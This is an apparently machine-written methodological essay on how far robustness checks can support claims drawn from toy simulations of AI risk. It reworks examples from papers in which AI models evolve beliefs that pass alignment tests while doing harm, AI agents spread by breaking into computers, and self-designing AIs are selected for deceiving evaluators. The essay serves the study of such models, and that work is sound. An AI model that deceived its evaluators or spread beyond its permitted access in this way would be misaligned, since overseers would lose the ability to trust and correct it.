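# What robustness analysis can establish about toy simulations of AI risk

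## Toy simulations of AI risk and the claims drawn from them

A toy simulation is a simplified computer or mathematical model that researchers build to study a mechanism rather than to copy a real system in detail. In AI safety, they use these models to study dangers that arise from many actors at once: companies racing each other to release a product, AI models passing or failing safety tests over many generations, and populations of AI agents that spread or die out. A model's target is the real process that the researchers want to learn about.

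Modelers know that most of the details in these models are false, so they often defend a result by changing some of the details, running the model again and checking whether the result persists. This practice is called robustness analysis, and a result is robust if it persists across a stated set of variations.

### How the simulations run

In an agent-based model, many separate agents follow rules, and their interactions produce the overall outcome. An evolutionary simulation also copies strategies or traits into the next round, making more copies of those that score better.

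- Agents: ten AI developers, six of them careful and four hasty.
- Rule: in every round each developer releases a product. The careful ones test it first and the hasty ones do not.
- Score: a careful developer earns 2 points. A hasty one earns 3, but has a one-in-ten chance of an accident that wipes out its points for that round.
- Copying: ten new developers replace the old ones. Each takes over the strategy of an old developer drawn at random, with chances in proportion to points.

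A hasty developer earns 2.7 points on average. The six careful developers together earn 12 points and the four hasty ones 10.8, so a new developer has a 10.8 in 22.8 chance of being hasty, or about 47 percent, up from 40. Repeating the calculation gives 55 percent after the second round, 62 after the third and 93 after the tenth, although no developer in the example ever decides to be less careful. Results from an actual run would vary around these figures because the accidents and the draws are random, so modellers run the same set-up many times. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) used 50 runs for each setting. It simulates the copying of AI models, each represented as a set of beliefs. A model's test score determines its chance of leaving copies, and a parameter called the selection strength sets how strongly a higher score raises that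 chance. Mutation swaps some of the beliefs in the copies.

A simulation without the copying line is an agent-based model with a fixed population. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes one built at Google DeepMind with 1,000 pairs, each made up of a user and a personal AI assistant. The user's values are a list of 60 numbers, and the assistant holds its own estimate of that list. In each round, the assistant moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values also shift under four influences: a small random step, a pull towards the average of the user's neighbours in a social network, a pull towards the assistant's estimate, and a pull towards the values that currently suit the surrounding society. Those suitable values then drift a little before the next round. Because the assistant's estimate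 always lags behind the user's values, its pull is in effect a pull towards the user's own past values. A standard run has 10,000 rounds.

### What a modeller can change

A parameter, such as the one-in-ten accident chance, is a number that a modeller can change without rewriting the rules. A structural assumption is a choice of rule, equation or component, such as the rule that an accident hurts only the developer who caused it.

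The difference matters even in the four-line example. Haste spreads there as long as 3 × (1 − accident chance) is more than 2, so the accident chance must be below one in three. Suppose instead that every developer, careful or hasty, loses one point in a round with an accident. A hasty developer then always finishes one point ahead, and haste spreads whatever the accident chance. The one-in-three threshold came from the rule about who loses points in an accident, and varying the accident chance alone would not have revealed that.

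Modellers also distinguish core assumptions, which they think produce the result and keep the same in every version of the model, from auxiliary assumptions, which they made for convenience and vary. In the example, the core assumptions might be that developers who rush earn more and that others imitate high earners, while the number of developers is auxiliary. This sorting is a judgement and can be wrong. A modeller might easily have treated the rule about who pays as auxiliary. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, draw on a related distinction between tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics solvable, and substantial assumptions, which have empirical support and describe causal relationships in the target.

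The usual classification of robustness comes from *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman 2008). The Volterra principle, from ecology, is that a poison that kills both predators and prey raises the number of prey relative to predators. A result has parameter robustness if it holds under different parameter values, structural robustness if it holds when the model's rules or components change, and representational robustness if it holds in a different modelling framework. For example, ecologists first derived the Volterra principle from differential equations for whole populations, and Weisberg and Reisman reproduced it in simulations of individual animals. Houkes and colleagues note that positive results for representational robustness are hard to find but seem more valuable, because models built with different techniques can more plausibly be considered independent.

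Whether a result is robust can also depend on its wording. *Models we Can Trust* (Istrate, 2021) gives a small example in which every agent is in state A or state B and prefers A. The simulation picks agents at random, and an agent in B switches to A when picked, so every agent ends up in A. If each agent instead has a small chance ε of choosing B by mistake, that statement is false for every ε above zero. A weaker statement still holds, which is that in the long run each agent is in A with probability 1 − ε. The original result also fails under a structural change in which the order of turns is no longer random and one agent in B never gets a turn, because that agent stays in B forever.

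### Four strengths of claim

Authors draw conclusions of very different strength from models like these, sometimes within one paper. The weakest is a possibility claim, that a certain outcome can happen. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model AI agents that break into computers and use them to launch more agents. They conclude that "unchecked growth can occur" once the population of agents passes a critical size, under a few assumptions they consider reasonable. They say that their model does not make precise predictions about real populations or establish whether any current population is near the critical size.

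In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider training that guarantees only that an AI's values match human values in all but a set fraction of situations. In their example, a railway junction has two trains and two switches, which allow four settings. Humans rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. An AI that agrees on the first three but rates the crash 1.0 passes any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings. With enough power to optimise, it will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where humans rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states alike, such a catastrophic set of values exists as soon as the test tolerates disagreement on a single state. This proves that such values are possible, but does not establish how often training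 would produce them.

A tendency claim is a stronger claim, that a mechanism tends to produce a particular outcome. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) studies AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line receives. If deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success on top of its genuine capability, Harris writes, "evolution will select for both capability and deception". This conclusion depends on that condition and on other assumptions. Reproductive success need not rise over time in the model. Harris proves that it converges on the highest reachable value under two further assumptions, that it has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself. A critic of the conclusion about deception can challenge any of these conditions.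 Philosophers of science call a conditional statement like this a robust theorem if it still holds when the auxiliary assumptions are varied. Such a theorem states that a core structure produces a certain result, other things equal.

A tendency claim gives the direction of an effect but not its size. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares language models with a theory of AI development races, is careful about this distinction. The theory predicts that the most common strategy becomes more cautious as the risk to the racer rises, but it does not predict a fixed amount of unsafe play.

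Size claims are about how much or when. Simulations produce numbers that can look very exact even when they don't justify a size claim. In the simulation behind *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), a "coexistence index" is 0.991 under moderate governance of AI, 0.320 under none and 0.352 under too much. This index is a scale inside the model. Before 0.320 could describe a society, someone would have to measure the inputs and work out how to measure the index in real institutions. The result for the made-up developers, 93% hasty after ten rounds, has the same problem. The arithmetic is correct, but a round has no length in months, and the 3 points don't come from a company's accounts.

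Finally, some papers claim that a given policy will prevent the outcome. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models AI companies, users and regulators with an equation in which a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the average. The simulation starts from 64 different mixtures of strategies, and with weak rewards and penalties all 64 runs end in the same uncooperative state. The paper concludes that only a balance of rewards and penalties leads to the ideal state, in which governments regulate, companies publish true information and users rely on it. Varying the starting mixture tests whether the result depends on where a run begins, but not whether it depends on the other payoffs, which stayed at their baseline values and determine what each party gains from cooperating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race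 Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also ends with policy advice, to reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, but bases it on an experiment with people as well as a model.

A policy claim is hard to support with a toy simulation, because the model has to represent correctly how the actors respond once the rules change. The ranking of the four claims is only rough, however, because we can sometimes know that a measure helps without knowing the size of the harm, as with seat belts.

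### Models as a source of hypotheses

A more modest use of these models avoids most of the difficulty. Tomašev and colleagues propose using lightweight models to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test with more resource-intensive methods, such as simulations in which language models play the people. In their model, users took much longer to recover from a sudden change in society when the assistant's pull was strong (above 0.25 on the model's scale) and its estimate updated slowly (less than a tenth of the way per round). A more intensive study could begin with those settings.

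Their equations also explain the effect. For a single user with no neighbours, in a society that drifts at a steady speed, the user's values lag society's by (α + λ) / (λ × w) rounds of drift. Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the speed at which its estimate updates, and w is the speed at which the user learns from society. At the standard settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40 rounds. It is 20 when α is zero, so the assistant doubles it. This is a good hypothesis because it is definite, it includes a mechanism, and someone could look for it in real users. Tomašev and colleagues say that simulations "cannot act as a replacement" for studying what happens when people adopt the technology.

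The same paper nevertheless ends by advising that alignment (the fitting of AI behaviour to human values) needs to adapt over time. That advice depends on the model's core assumption that society drifts in the right direction. The paper lists this assumption among its limitations, and varying α, λ or w cannot test it. If society were drifting towards, say, the erosion of human rights, an assistant that held users to their earlier values might protect them.

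Some scholars give simple models even more modest readings. Istrate lists several from the debate over economic models: credible worlds, analogies, thought experiments, fables and something like children's toys.

### The missing check against outcomes

In most fields, the argument over how to read a model would matter less because people could compare the model with what happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, gives the example of flood models, which actuaries can check against flood records. But the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and records of near misses are poor. Waiting for the catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help people avoid them.

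Policy claims face a further obstacle because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government did not choose, as *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) points out. Some of the quantities in these models cannot be observed even in the present. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates AI providers, their customers and the benchmarks that score AI models, calls predicting new market data the gold-standard test and explains why it is unavailable. The simulation uses the true capabilities of AI systems, the true satisfaction of customers and the real motives of providers, but only market shares, benchmark scores and incident counts can be observed. The paper instead ties several of the inputs to outside data.

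There is evidence about parts of the simulated mechanisms. Crawley and Tanaka built their model from three things that researchers have observed separately: AI agents with high skill at cyberattacks, groups of agents that become more capable as they grow, and groups that pursue goals nobody intended. Nobody has observed the population explosion that the model derives from them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded the evidence on eight properties that bear on loss of control, and none reached "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments of studies, but was rated only "weakly plausible", partly because the AI models studied might have been matching patterns in artificial prompts.

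Houkes and colleagues observe that robustness analysis, if it could count as evidence, would be especially valuable in this situation, where a model is hard to validate in any other way. Jackson and colleagues list related checks among the partial substitutes for outcome data. If a model's output changes little when an uncertain input changes a lot, an error in that input matters less. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent. They add that neither property guarantees that the model represents the real risk.

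## Parameter sweeps

A parameter sweep runs a model at many parameter values to see where a result holds. It is usually the easiest check to run on a toy simulation, because the modeller only changes numbers in a settings file, not the program itself. How informative the sweep is depends on which parameters the modeller varies, over what ranges, and whether they vary separately or together. Eicher's simulation of AI models under alignment tests is a useful first case because readers can predict several of its results by hand.

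### A model of beliefs and tests

Each belief in Eicher's model has two numbers. Its alignment signal is what it adds to an AI model's score on an alignment test, and its true value is the good or harm it does in the world. The testers observe only the signals. A belief with a positive signal and a negative true value is deceptive, because it helps the AI model pass the test and does harm afterwards.

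In the basic version (Level 0), the program draws two independent random numbers for each belief, Z₁ and Z₂, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true value is Z₁ and the signal is ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)Z₂. The parameter ρ (rho) is the correlation between the true value and the signal, and it represents the quality of the test. At ρ = 1 the signal equals the true value, and at ρ = 0 it carries no information about the true value. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π), or 25 percent at ρ = 0, about 17 percent at ρ = 0.5 and zero at ρ = 1.

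Eicher's earlier write-up of the project, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, lists the settings. Each of 300 AI models has 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000. Each of the 100 test questions activates a random tenth of the beliefs, and a model's score is the average signal of its activated beliefs. Then 300 new models replace the old ones. Each is an exact copy of an old model, chosen with probability proportional to e^(β × score), where β (beta) is the selection strength. A model that scores 0.1 more than another is 1.1 times as likely to be copied at β = 1 and 4.5 times as likely at β = 15. The copying continues for 100 generations.

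### Results that a reader can predict

Eicher first varied ρ from 0 to 1. The final average true value rose from −0.028 to 0.398, and the deceptive share fell from 0.347 to zero. Varying β from 1 to 15 had much less effect. The final true value stayed between 0.174 and 0.227, and the deceptive share between 0.190 and 0.214. The population did settle sooner when selection was strong.

The result for ρ follows almost directly from the formula for the signal. With normal variables of this kind, a belief with signal a has an expected true value of ρ × a. The final average signal was about 0.4 at every ρ, so the expected final true value is about 0.4 × ρ, which is zero at ρ = 0, 0.2 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.4 at ρ = 1. The runs, including the β sweep at ρ = 0.5, produced nearly the same values. Eicher calls it "relatively trivial" that deceptive models are less likely to emerge when the examiner is better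 at recognising beliefs with true value. The sweep is still worth running, because a mismatch with the formula would have exposed a bug, but it can't show whether real alignment tests have a high or a low ρ.

The figure of 0.4 has a plain origin too. Nothing in Level 0 creates new combinations of beliefs, so selection can at best fill the population with copies of the highest scorer among the original 300 models. An average of 50 random signals has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the highest of 300 such averages should lie about 2.9 standard deviations above zero, at 0.41. Stronger selection reaches that ceiling sooner but can't pass it. The small effect of β therefore comes from the rule of exact copying, and from a population size and a number of beliefs that the β sweep left alone. (Eicher removes the ceiling in a later version by letting the copies mutate.)

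Level 1 varies ρ and β together. Below ρ = 0.6, Eicher found that stronger selection went with a slightly lower true value, and suggests that stronger selection spreads more deceptive beliefs through the whole population. But it had no clear effect on the share of deceptive beliefs. The formula also gives no reason to expect a decline, since for any positive ρ the expected true value falls only if the average signal falls, so the decline may just be noise.

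### Three clusters instead of one

In Level 2, Eicher replaced the single cloud of beliefs with three clusters. Benign beliefs average 0.7 on both signal and true value, neutral ones 0.2 on signal and 0.1 on true value, and deceptive ones 0.7 on signal and −0.7 on true value. Another sweep of β from 1 to 15 gave a final true value between −0.048 and −0.080, compared with about +0.2 for the single cloud.

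The sign of the true value depends on the distribution of beliefs, which is a structural assumption, and sweeping β within either version does not reveal this. Each sweep looks stable on its own. Someone who had only the one-cluster version could have tried a hundred more values of β, found a positive true value every time, and concluded that the population ends up mildly beneficial however strongly the testers select.

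However, Eicher changed both the shape of the distribution and the quality of the test, and the second change probably explains most of the reversal. According to the settings in the earlier write-up, the clusters hold 30 percent benign, 30 percent neutral and 40 percent deceptive beliefs. Those shares, and the spreads listed with them, imply that the average true value starts at −0.04 and that the correlation between signal and true value is about −0.07. In the one-cluster sweep of β, the correlation was 0.5. By the formula above, the one-cluster model would also end slightly below zero at ρ = −0.07, but Eicher's sweep of ρ started at 0 and so did not include this case.

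A second result from Level 2 is less alarming than it looks. When the deceptive cluster made up 0.1 of the initial beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 0.318, which Eicher calls "a troubling result". But the 0.1 counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 0.318 counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative true value, whichever cluster it came from. About 42 percent of the neutral beliefs have a negative true value, and most of those have a positive signal. By the second measure, the deceptive share starts at 0.27 to 0.30, depending on how the program rescales the other two clusters, and rises by a few percentage points. With a deceptive cluster of 0.5, the share starts at 0.52 to 0.55 and ends at 0.553, so it hardly increases.

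### Moving parameters separately or together

A one-at-a-time sweep varies one parameter while holding the others at their baseline values, then resets it and moves on to the next. With ten parameters and five values of each, including the baseline, this takes only 41 settings. The results are also easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the parameter that was varied.

Changing one parameter at a time can miss the combined effect of several changes, as in the earlier example of made-up AI developers. Haste spreads there as long as a hasty developer's average score stays above 2. The score starts at 2.7, which is 3 points multiplied by a 0.9 chance of avoiding an accident. Cutting the points to 2.4 lowers the score to 2.16, and raising the accident chance from 0.1 to 0.25 instead lowers it to 2.25, so haste still spreads in both cases. A modeller who tested only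 these separate changes would report that the result survived both. But making both changes together lowers the score to 1.8, and haste dies out.

A grid sweep would catch this because it tries every combination, but it can take too long to run. Five values for each of ten parameters make 9,765,625 settings. At one second per run, that is 16 weeks of computing, or more than 15 years with Eicher's 50 runs per setting. Grids are practical for two or three parameters, as in Level 1.

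A global sweep varies all the parameters at once and tests a sample of the possible combinations of values. The simplest method draws every parameter at random from its range. Latin hypercube sampling spreads the draws more evenly by dividing each parameter's range into as many slices as there are combinations to test and drawing one value from each slice. Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) used it in *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* to explore an agent-based model of foxes, bandicoots and grass. They tested 650 combinations of values for 13 parameters and ran each combination five times.

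*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to argue against sweeps that change one parameter at a time. The range of each parameter can be drawn as one dimension of a cube, with the baseline at the centre. Changing one parameter moves the model at most to the middle of a face and never towards a corner, so every point in the sweep lies inside the ball that just touches the faces. With two parameters, the ball is a circle that fills 79 percent of a square. With three it fills 52 percent of the cube, and with ten about 0.25 percent. The sweep covers even less than these figures suggest, because it only visits a few straight lines inside the ball.

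Missing nearly all of the cube's volume may not matter, however. If the parameters' effects simply add up, a one-at-a-time sweep still finds all of them. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, make an exception for models proved to be linear. The corners may also be implausible, because every parameter is extreme there at once. But simulations of AI risk, even the four-line example, are full of products, thresholds and feedback, and few modellers have good enough evidence for their baseline to ignore everything far from it.

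### Sobol indices

After varying all the parameters together, the modeller has to work out which of them mattered. The modeller can do this with Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the output.

The first-order index of X is the variance of E[Y | X] divided by the variance of Y, where E[Y | X] is the average output at a given value of X while all the other inputs vary. It equals the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if X were known exactly. The total index is the average variance that remains when every input except X is known, divided by the variance of Y. It includes X's interactions with the other inputs, through which a parameter can matter a great deal even if its first-order index is zero. If the total index is zero, the parameter has no effect on the result anywhere in the ranges, except possibly at isolated points.

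The standard illustration is Y = X₁ × X₂, with both inputs independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

- One at a time from the centre: at X₁ = X₂ = 0, moving either input alone leaves Y at zero, so neither seems to do anything.
- First-order index: at any value of X₁, the average of Y is X₁ × 0 = 0. The average never changes, so the index is 0 for X₁, and likewise for X₂.
- Total index: each input has a variance of 1/3, so Y has a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If X₂ is known, the variance that remains is X₂²/3, which averages 1/9. The index is therefore 1 for X₁, and likewise for X₂.

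All of the variation comes from the combination of X₁ and X₂, and the two total indices add up to 2 because each counts it. Moving the parameters together also isn't enough if the modeller reports only first-order indices. Whether the one-at-a-time sweep fails depends on the baseline. With a baseline of X₁ = X₂ = 0.5, sweeping X₁ from −1 to 1 would change Y from −0.5 to 0.5.

Saves and colleagues trained a neural network on their simulation runs to predict whether foxes and bandicoots would both survive, then computed the indices on its predictions. One parameter had a first-order index of only 7.6 percent but a total index of 45.9 percent.

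*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep speeding up AI research through better software alone. In the model, an explosion requires two ratios to exceed one. The efficiency ratio is the yearly growth in what AI systems achieve per unit of computing power, divided by the growth in research staff. The capability ratio depends on how fast AI takes over the research tasks that still need humans. Efficiency growth had a first-order index of 0.45, and the other five inputs together accounted for 0.24. The remaining 0.31 comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs, so the total index for efficiency growth is 0.76. These inputs interact because a rate of efficiency growth that is enough when research staff grows slowly can be too low when it grows fast.

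Estimating total indices takes many runs. The usual sampling scheme needs N × (Q + 2) settings for Q parameters, where N is the size of the basic sample. *SSRCA* (2025) used this scheme when comparing a new machine-learning method with Sobol's on agent-based models. With ten parameters and N = 1,024, the scheme needs 12,288 settings, and a model with random events needs several runs of each. If a toy simulation runs in a second, the whole analysis takes a few days at most, even at 20 runs per setting, so computing time is a weak reason to omit total indices.

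### Fourteen checks on a simulated insurance market

Published simulations of AI risk often stop at a one-at-a-time sweep. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms, using a language model to decide whether each firm adopts AI tools and whether it insures against the losses they cause. They ran the market with and without insurance under three random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random draws. After 300 simulated days, 84.38 percent of firms used AI with insurance available and 74.97 percent without it. Bankruptcies averaged 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without.

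They then tested a lower and a higher value for each of seven parameters, including the price of insurance, the severity of AI losses and the density of the network through which firms influence each other. In all fourteen checks, insurance raised adoption by between 3.85 and 12.59 percentage points and never increased bankruptcies.

The fourteen checks are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all used the same seed. At the standard settings, the three seeds gave adoption gaps of 5.92, 13.38 and 8.93 points, so changing only the seed moved the result almost as much as the fourteen changes did. In the network checks, a sparser network gave a gap of 12.59 points and a denser one 12.21, while the standard network gave 5.92 with the same seed, if the three baseline gaps are in the same order as the paper's list of seeds. It is more likely that any change sends the firms down a different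 path than that the effect of insurance happens to be smallest at the density the modellers chose as standard. One seed per setting is too few to separate this variation from the effect of density.

The checks also cover a narrow range of settings. There are 128 ways of setting the seven parts to low or high, and Yuan and colleagues tried none of them, so we don't know what happens when, for example, insurance is expensive and also protects poorly. They left some parameters out of the sweep. One of these multiplies losses above a catastrophic threshold by 12, a surprising omission in a study of insurance against rare, large losses. Two structural assumptions also matter. The program pays valid claims before it checks whether a firm is bankrupt, and no single failure hits all the customers of one AI vendor at once. Yuan and colleagues name both as things to test next.

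The fourteen checks support only the claim that, with one seed, the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact setting of any one of the seven parts.

### A share of settings is not a probability

Global sweeps give the share of settings in which a result appears. In the intelligence-explosion model, 49 percent of 200,000 random draws produced an explosion. According to the paper, this should not be reported as a 49 percent chance of an explosion, because the figure is a share of draws "from input distributions chosen to span the published evidence", and the data are too noisy for a precise probability even if the model is right.

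The share of runs that produce a given outcome depends on the ranges as much as on the model. In the first sweep by Saves and colleagues, foxes and bandicoots both survived in 13 percent of runs. They then narrowed three of the 13 ranges, including the proportion of grassland open to hunting, which they cut from 0–100 percent to 0–30 percent. Both species then survived in 58 percent of runs, although the rules of the model were the same. Neither figure measures how likely foxes and bandicoots are to coexist anywhere. Saves and colleagues had a good reason to narrow the ranges, since they wanted to study the region where the outcome was in doubt, but a modeller could do the same to make a result look robust. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's worry that modellers may adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks acceptable.

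A share is a probability only if the input distributions reflect how likely each value is in the real world, including how the inputs vary together, and the model's structure is right. Repeated measurements can sometimes satisfy the first condition for a physical quantity. It is hard to see how anyone could satisfy it for the selection strength in Eicher's model, which has no agreed unit outside the program.

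A comparison between two outputs can be less sensitive to the chosen parameter ranges than a share of draws usually is. In the intelligence-explosion model, the efficiency ratio was lower than the capability ratio in 80 percent of draws, which makes efficiency the more likely bottleneck. Both ratios have the growth of research staff in the denominator, so that uncertain input cancels out of the comparison. The 80 percent is still a share of draws, and it still depends on the ranges chosen for the other inputs.

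A sweep can also locate the boundary where a result stops holding. Saves and colleagues found one where hunting zones cover about 31 percent of the grassland. Above that, most runs ended with both species extinct if the hunting quota for bandicoots was over 18 percent. Istrate suggests using such boundaries to ask whether the real world's parameters lie in a region where the result changes smoothly or near a point where it changes abruptly. The modeller needs measurements to answer this, but at least knows what to measure. A boundary holds only for the parameters and ranges already tried, and a later sweep can move it, as happened to a well-known result about learning in networks.

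### Significance tests on simulated data

Many papers report a p-value for the difference between two settings of a simulation. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. In an experiment with people or animals, it is informative partly because observations are hard to collect. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014) point out in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* that running a simulation again takes very little effort, so the modeller can get nearly any p-value by choosing the number of runs.

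Suppose the average results of two settings differ by 0.01, and single runs of each setting have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 50 runs of each setting, the typical p-value is about 0.6. With 5,000 runs of each, it is below one in a million, even though the difference is still 0.01.

White and colleagues also object that modellers already know the test's answer, because putting two different equations into a program makes the outputs differ at least slightly. Their main example is a model of a rocky reef, whose builders used about 24,000 runs to compare three assumptions about how lobsters hunt. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵, but the builders disregarded it, compared the outcomes by eye and concluded that the choice of assumption made little difference. The test statistic they reported supports this conclusion, since it implies that the choice explained only about half a percent of the variation.

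The insurance simulation has a more extreme case. Yuan and colleagues tested whether firms' traits and industries help explain how favourably the firms rate adopting AI, and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The program gives the language model those traits in its instructions. The test still has a little value, because the model's ratings might not have depended on them, but the tiny p-value mostly reflects the very large number of simulated decisions. The effect size is more informative, with traits and industry explaining about 20 percent of the variation left after allowing for the day and the seed.

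The main result has a modest p-value of 0.025 because it compares only three pairs of runs. With 30 pairs and the same average gap and spread, the p-value would fall below one in a billion. The extra runs would measure the average gap in the program much more precisely but add no information about real insurance.

White and colleagues recommend reporting the size of a difference and deciding beforehand what size would matter. The number of runs then depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. Saves and colleagues chose the number of runs this way for their second sweep. They wanted to know the average outcome at each setting to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for coexistence. They calculated from the first sweep that this would take about 20 runs on average, so they ran each setting 20 times.

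## Ablations

An ablation removes or disables a component of the simulation and leaves the rest alone, whereas a parameter sweep changes numerical values. If the result disappears, that component is necessary for it, at least in this model and with the other parts set as they were.

Without the copying rule, the share of hasty developers among the ten made-up AI developers from earlier stays at 40 percent instead of rising to 93, so haste needs copying to spread in the model. But the ablation doesn't show that copying is enough. If the chance of an accident is one in two, a hasty developer averages 1.5 points and a careful one averages 2, so copying drives haste out. The ablation also can't show that copying matters among real developers, who might become hasty because their investors demand it rather than because they copy each other. The model contains no investors, so removing parts of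 it can't reveal their influence.

### How removals mislead

When either of two components is enough to produce a result, removing only one leaves the result in place. Suppose every developer earns 2 points, and a hasty one earns another point for reaching the market first and another from investors who like speed, but has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. A hasty developer then averages 3.6 points. Removing either bonus lowers that to 2.7, which is still more than a careful developer's 2, so haste spreads. A modeller who removed one bonus at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers the average to 1.8, and haste dies out.

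A removal can also change more than the modeller intended. Setting the accident chance to zero raises hasty developers' average score from 2.7 to 3 points and makes copying depend less on luck. If haste then spreads faster, either change could be the reason. To test the effect of luck alone, the modeller could give every hasty developer exactly 2.7 points in every round.

The same problem affects mutation in Eicher's simulation of AI models under alignment tests. Earlier levels copy models exactly, but in Level 3 some of the models' beliefs mutate. At a selection strength of 15, this raised the average final test score, which Eicher calls fitness, from 0.698 to 0.962. High scores therefore need mutation in this model, but switching mutation off also removes all new variation. A version without mutation could instead create new combinations by mixing the beliefs of two parents. Comparing that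 version with Level 3 would show whether mutation itself matters or whether any source of variation would do.

The higher scores did not come with higher true values. With mutation, the final true value was −0.058 at a selection strength of 1 and −0.083 at 15. A rough calculation explains why. Beliefs with a high signal come almost entirely from the benign and deceptive clusters, whose true values average 0.7 and −0.7. If Level 3 mixes these clusters in a ratio of 30 to 40, as the Level 2 settings do, their joint average is −0.1. Mutation helps the population find beliefs with high signals, but these come from both clusters, and the signal doesn't distinguish between them, so the true value drifts towards −0.1.

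### A claim of synergy

Level 3's second new component gives each question and each belief a random list of 16 numbers, and a question activates a belief more strongly when their lists are similar. Eicher ran all four combinations of this similarity component and mutation. At a selection strength of 15, the score was 0.698 with neither, 0.712 with similarity alone, 0.962 with mutation alone and 0.992 with both.

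Eicher writes that similarity "seemed to have a galvanising effect" when combined with mutation. Readers can check this using the results for all four combinations of the two. Similarity adds 0.014 without mutation and 0.030 with it. The difference of 0.016 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects don't account for. It is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably more than noise, but it is much smaller than the 0.264 that mutation adds alone.

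The claim at Level 4 is bigger but rests on fewer of the possible combinations. This level adds two things testers might do. Adaptive tests drop weak questions and add new ones, such as questions aimed at beliefs common among successful models. Better detection means that ρ, the correlation between signal and true value, rises slowly during the run. Eicher compared adaptive tests, better detection and mutation individually with a baseline that had none of them, then ran all three together.

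Adaptive tests alone lowered the average true value by 0.060. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may disrupt the population until it adapts. Better detection alone lowered the share of deceptive beliefs by 0.044 and raised the true value by 0.048, although the rise narrowly missed statistical significance. The combined scenario raised the true value by 0.122 and lowered the deceptive share by 0.087. Eicher calls this an "emergent synergy" in which each mechanism makes up for the limits of the others: mutation supplies variation, adaptive tests supply selection pressure, and better detection directs that pressure at the right trait.

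The test scores don't fit this description. On their own, mutation raised the score by 0.150, adaptive tests raised it by 0.010, and better detection lowered it by 0.101. These effects add up to a gain of 0.059, but the combined scenario scored 0.006 below the baseline. The paper's conclusion lists the test score among three significant improvements, but the score did not improve, and the results section gives a p-value of 0.554 for the difference.

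The results for true value are more favourable to the claim. The separate effects of adaptive tests and better detection add up to −0.012, so mutation alone would have to add about 0.134 for the three effects to sum to the combined gain of 0.122. The Level 3 results make that unlikely, since mutation there raised scores a great deal while true value stayed below zero. So there is probably some interaction, but it might involve only mutation and better detection. Once the signals carry more information about true value, a population that keeps producing new combinations can use that information, with or without adaptive tests.

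Part of the benefit of better detection also follows from the simulation's setup, because raising ρ lowers the expected share of deceptive beliefs even before any selection. As in the earlier sweep of ρ, the drop of 0.044 can't show whether developers could build such a test. The loss in test score, which Eicher describes as "economically destructive", may also follow partly from the setup. If the program raises ρ by rewriting the signals, a model's score can change even when its beliefs do not.

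### The missing combinations

A full factorial design runs every combination of components. Three components that are each on or off make eight combinations, and Eicher ran five, leaving out the three pairs. The table below gives changes in true value for all eight under two explanations. The numbers for adaptive tests, better detection and all three together are close to Eicher's, and the rest are invented.

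| Components switched on | Mutation and detection are enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Mutation | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Adaptive tests | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Better detection | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Mutation and adaptive tests | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Mutation and better detection | +0.18 | +0.03 |
| Adaptive tests and better detection | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| All three | +0.12 | +0.12 |

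The two explanations agree on all five combinations that Eicher ran. They differ only for mutation with better detection, so running that combination would decide between them. If those two components are enough, removing adaptive tests from the full set raises the true value from 0.12 to 0.18, and testers would do better without them. If all three are needed, removing adaptive tests lowers the true value to 0.03.

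The other pairs matter too, because their results may differ. With all eight numbers, the three-way interaction is the value for all three components, minus the values for the three pairs, plus the values for the three single components, minus the value for none. This is 0 in the middle column and 0.15 in the right-hand column, so only the right-hand column shows a synergy of three mechanisms.

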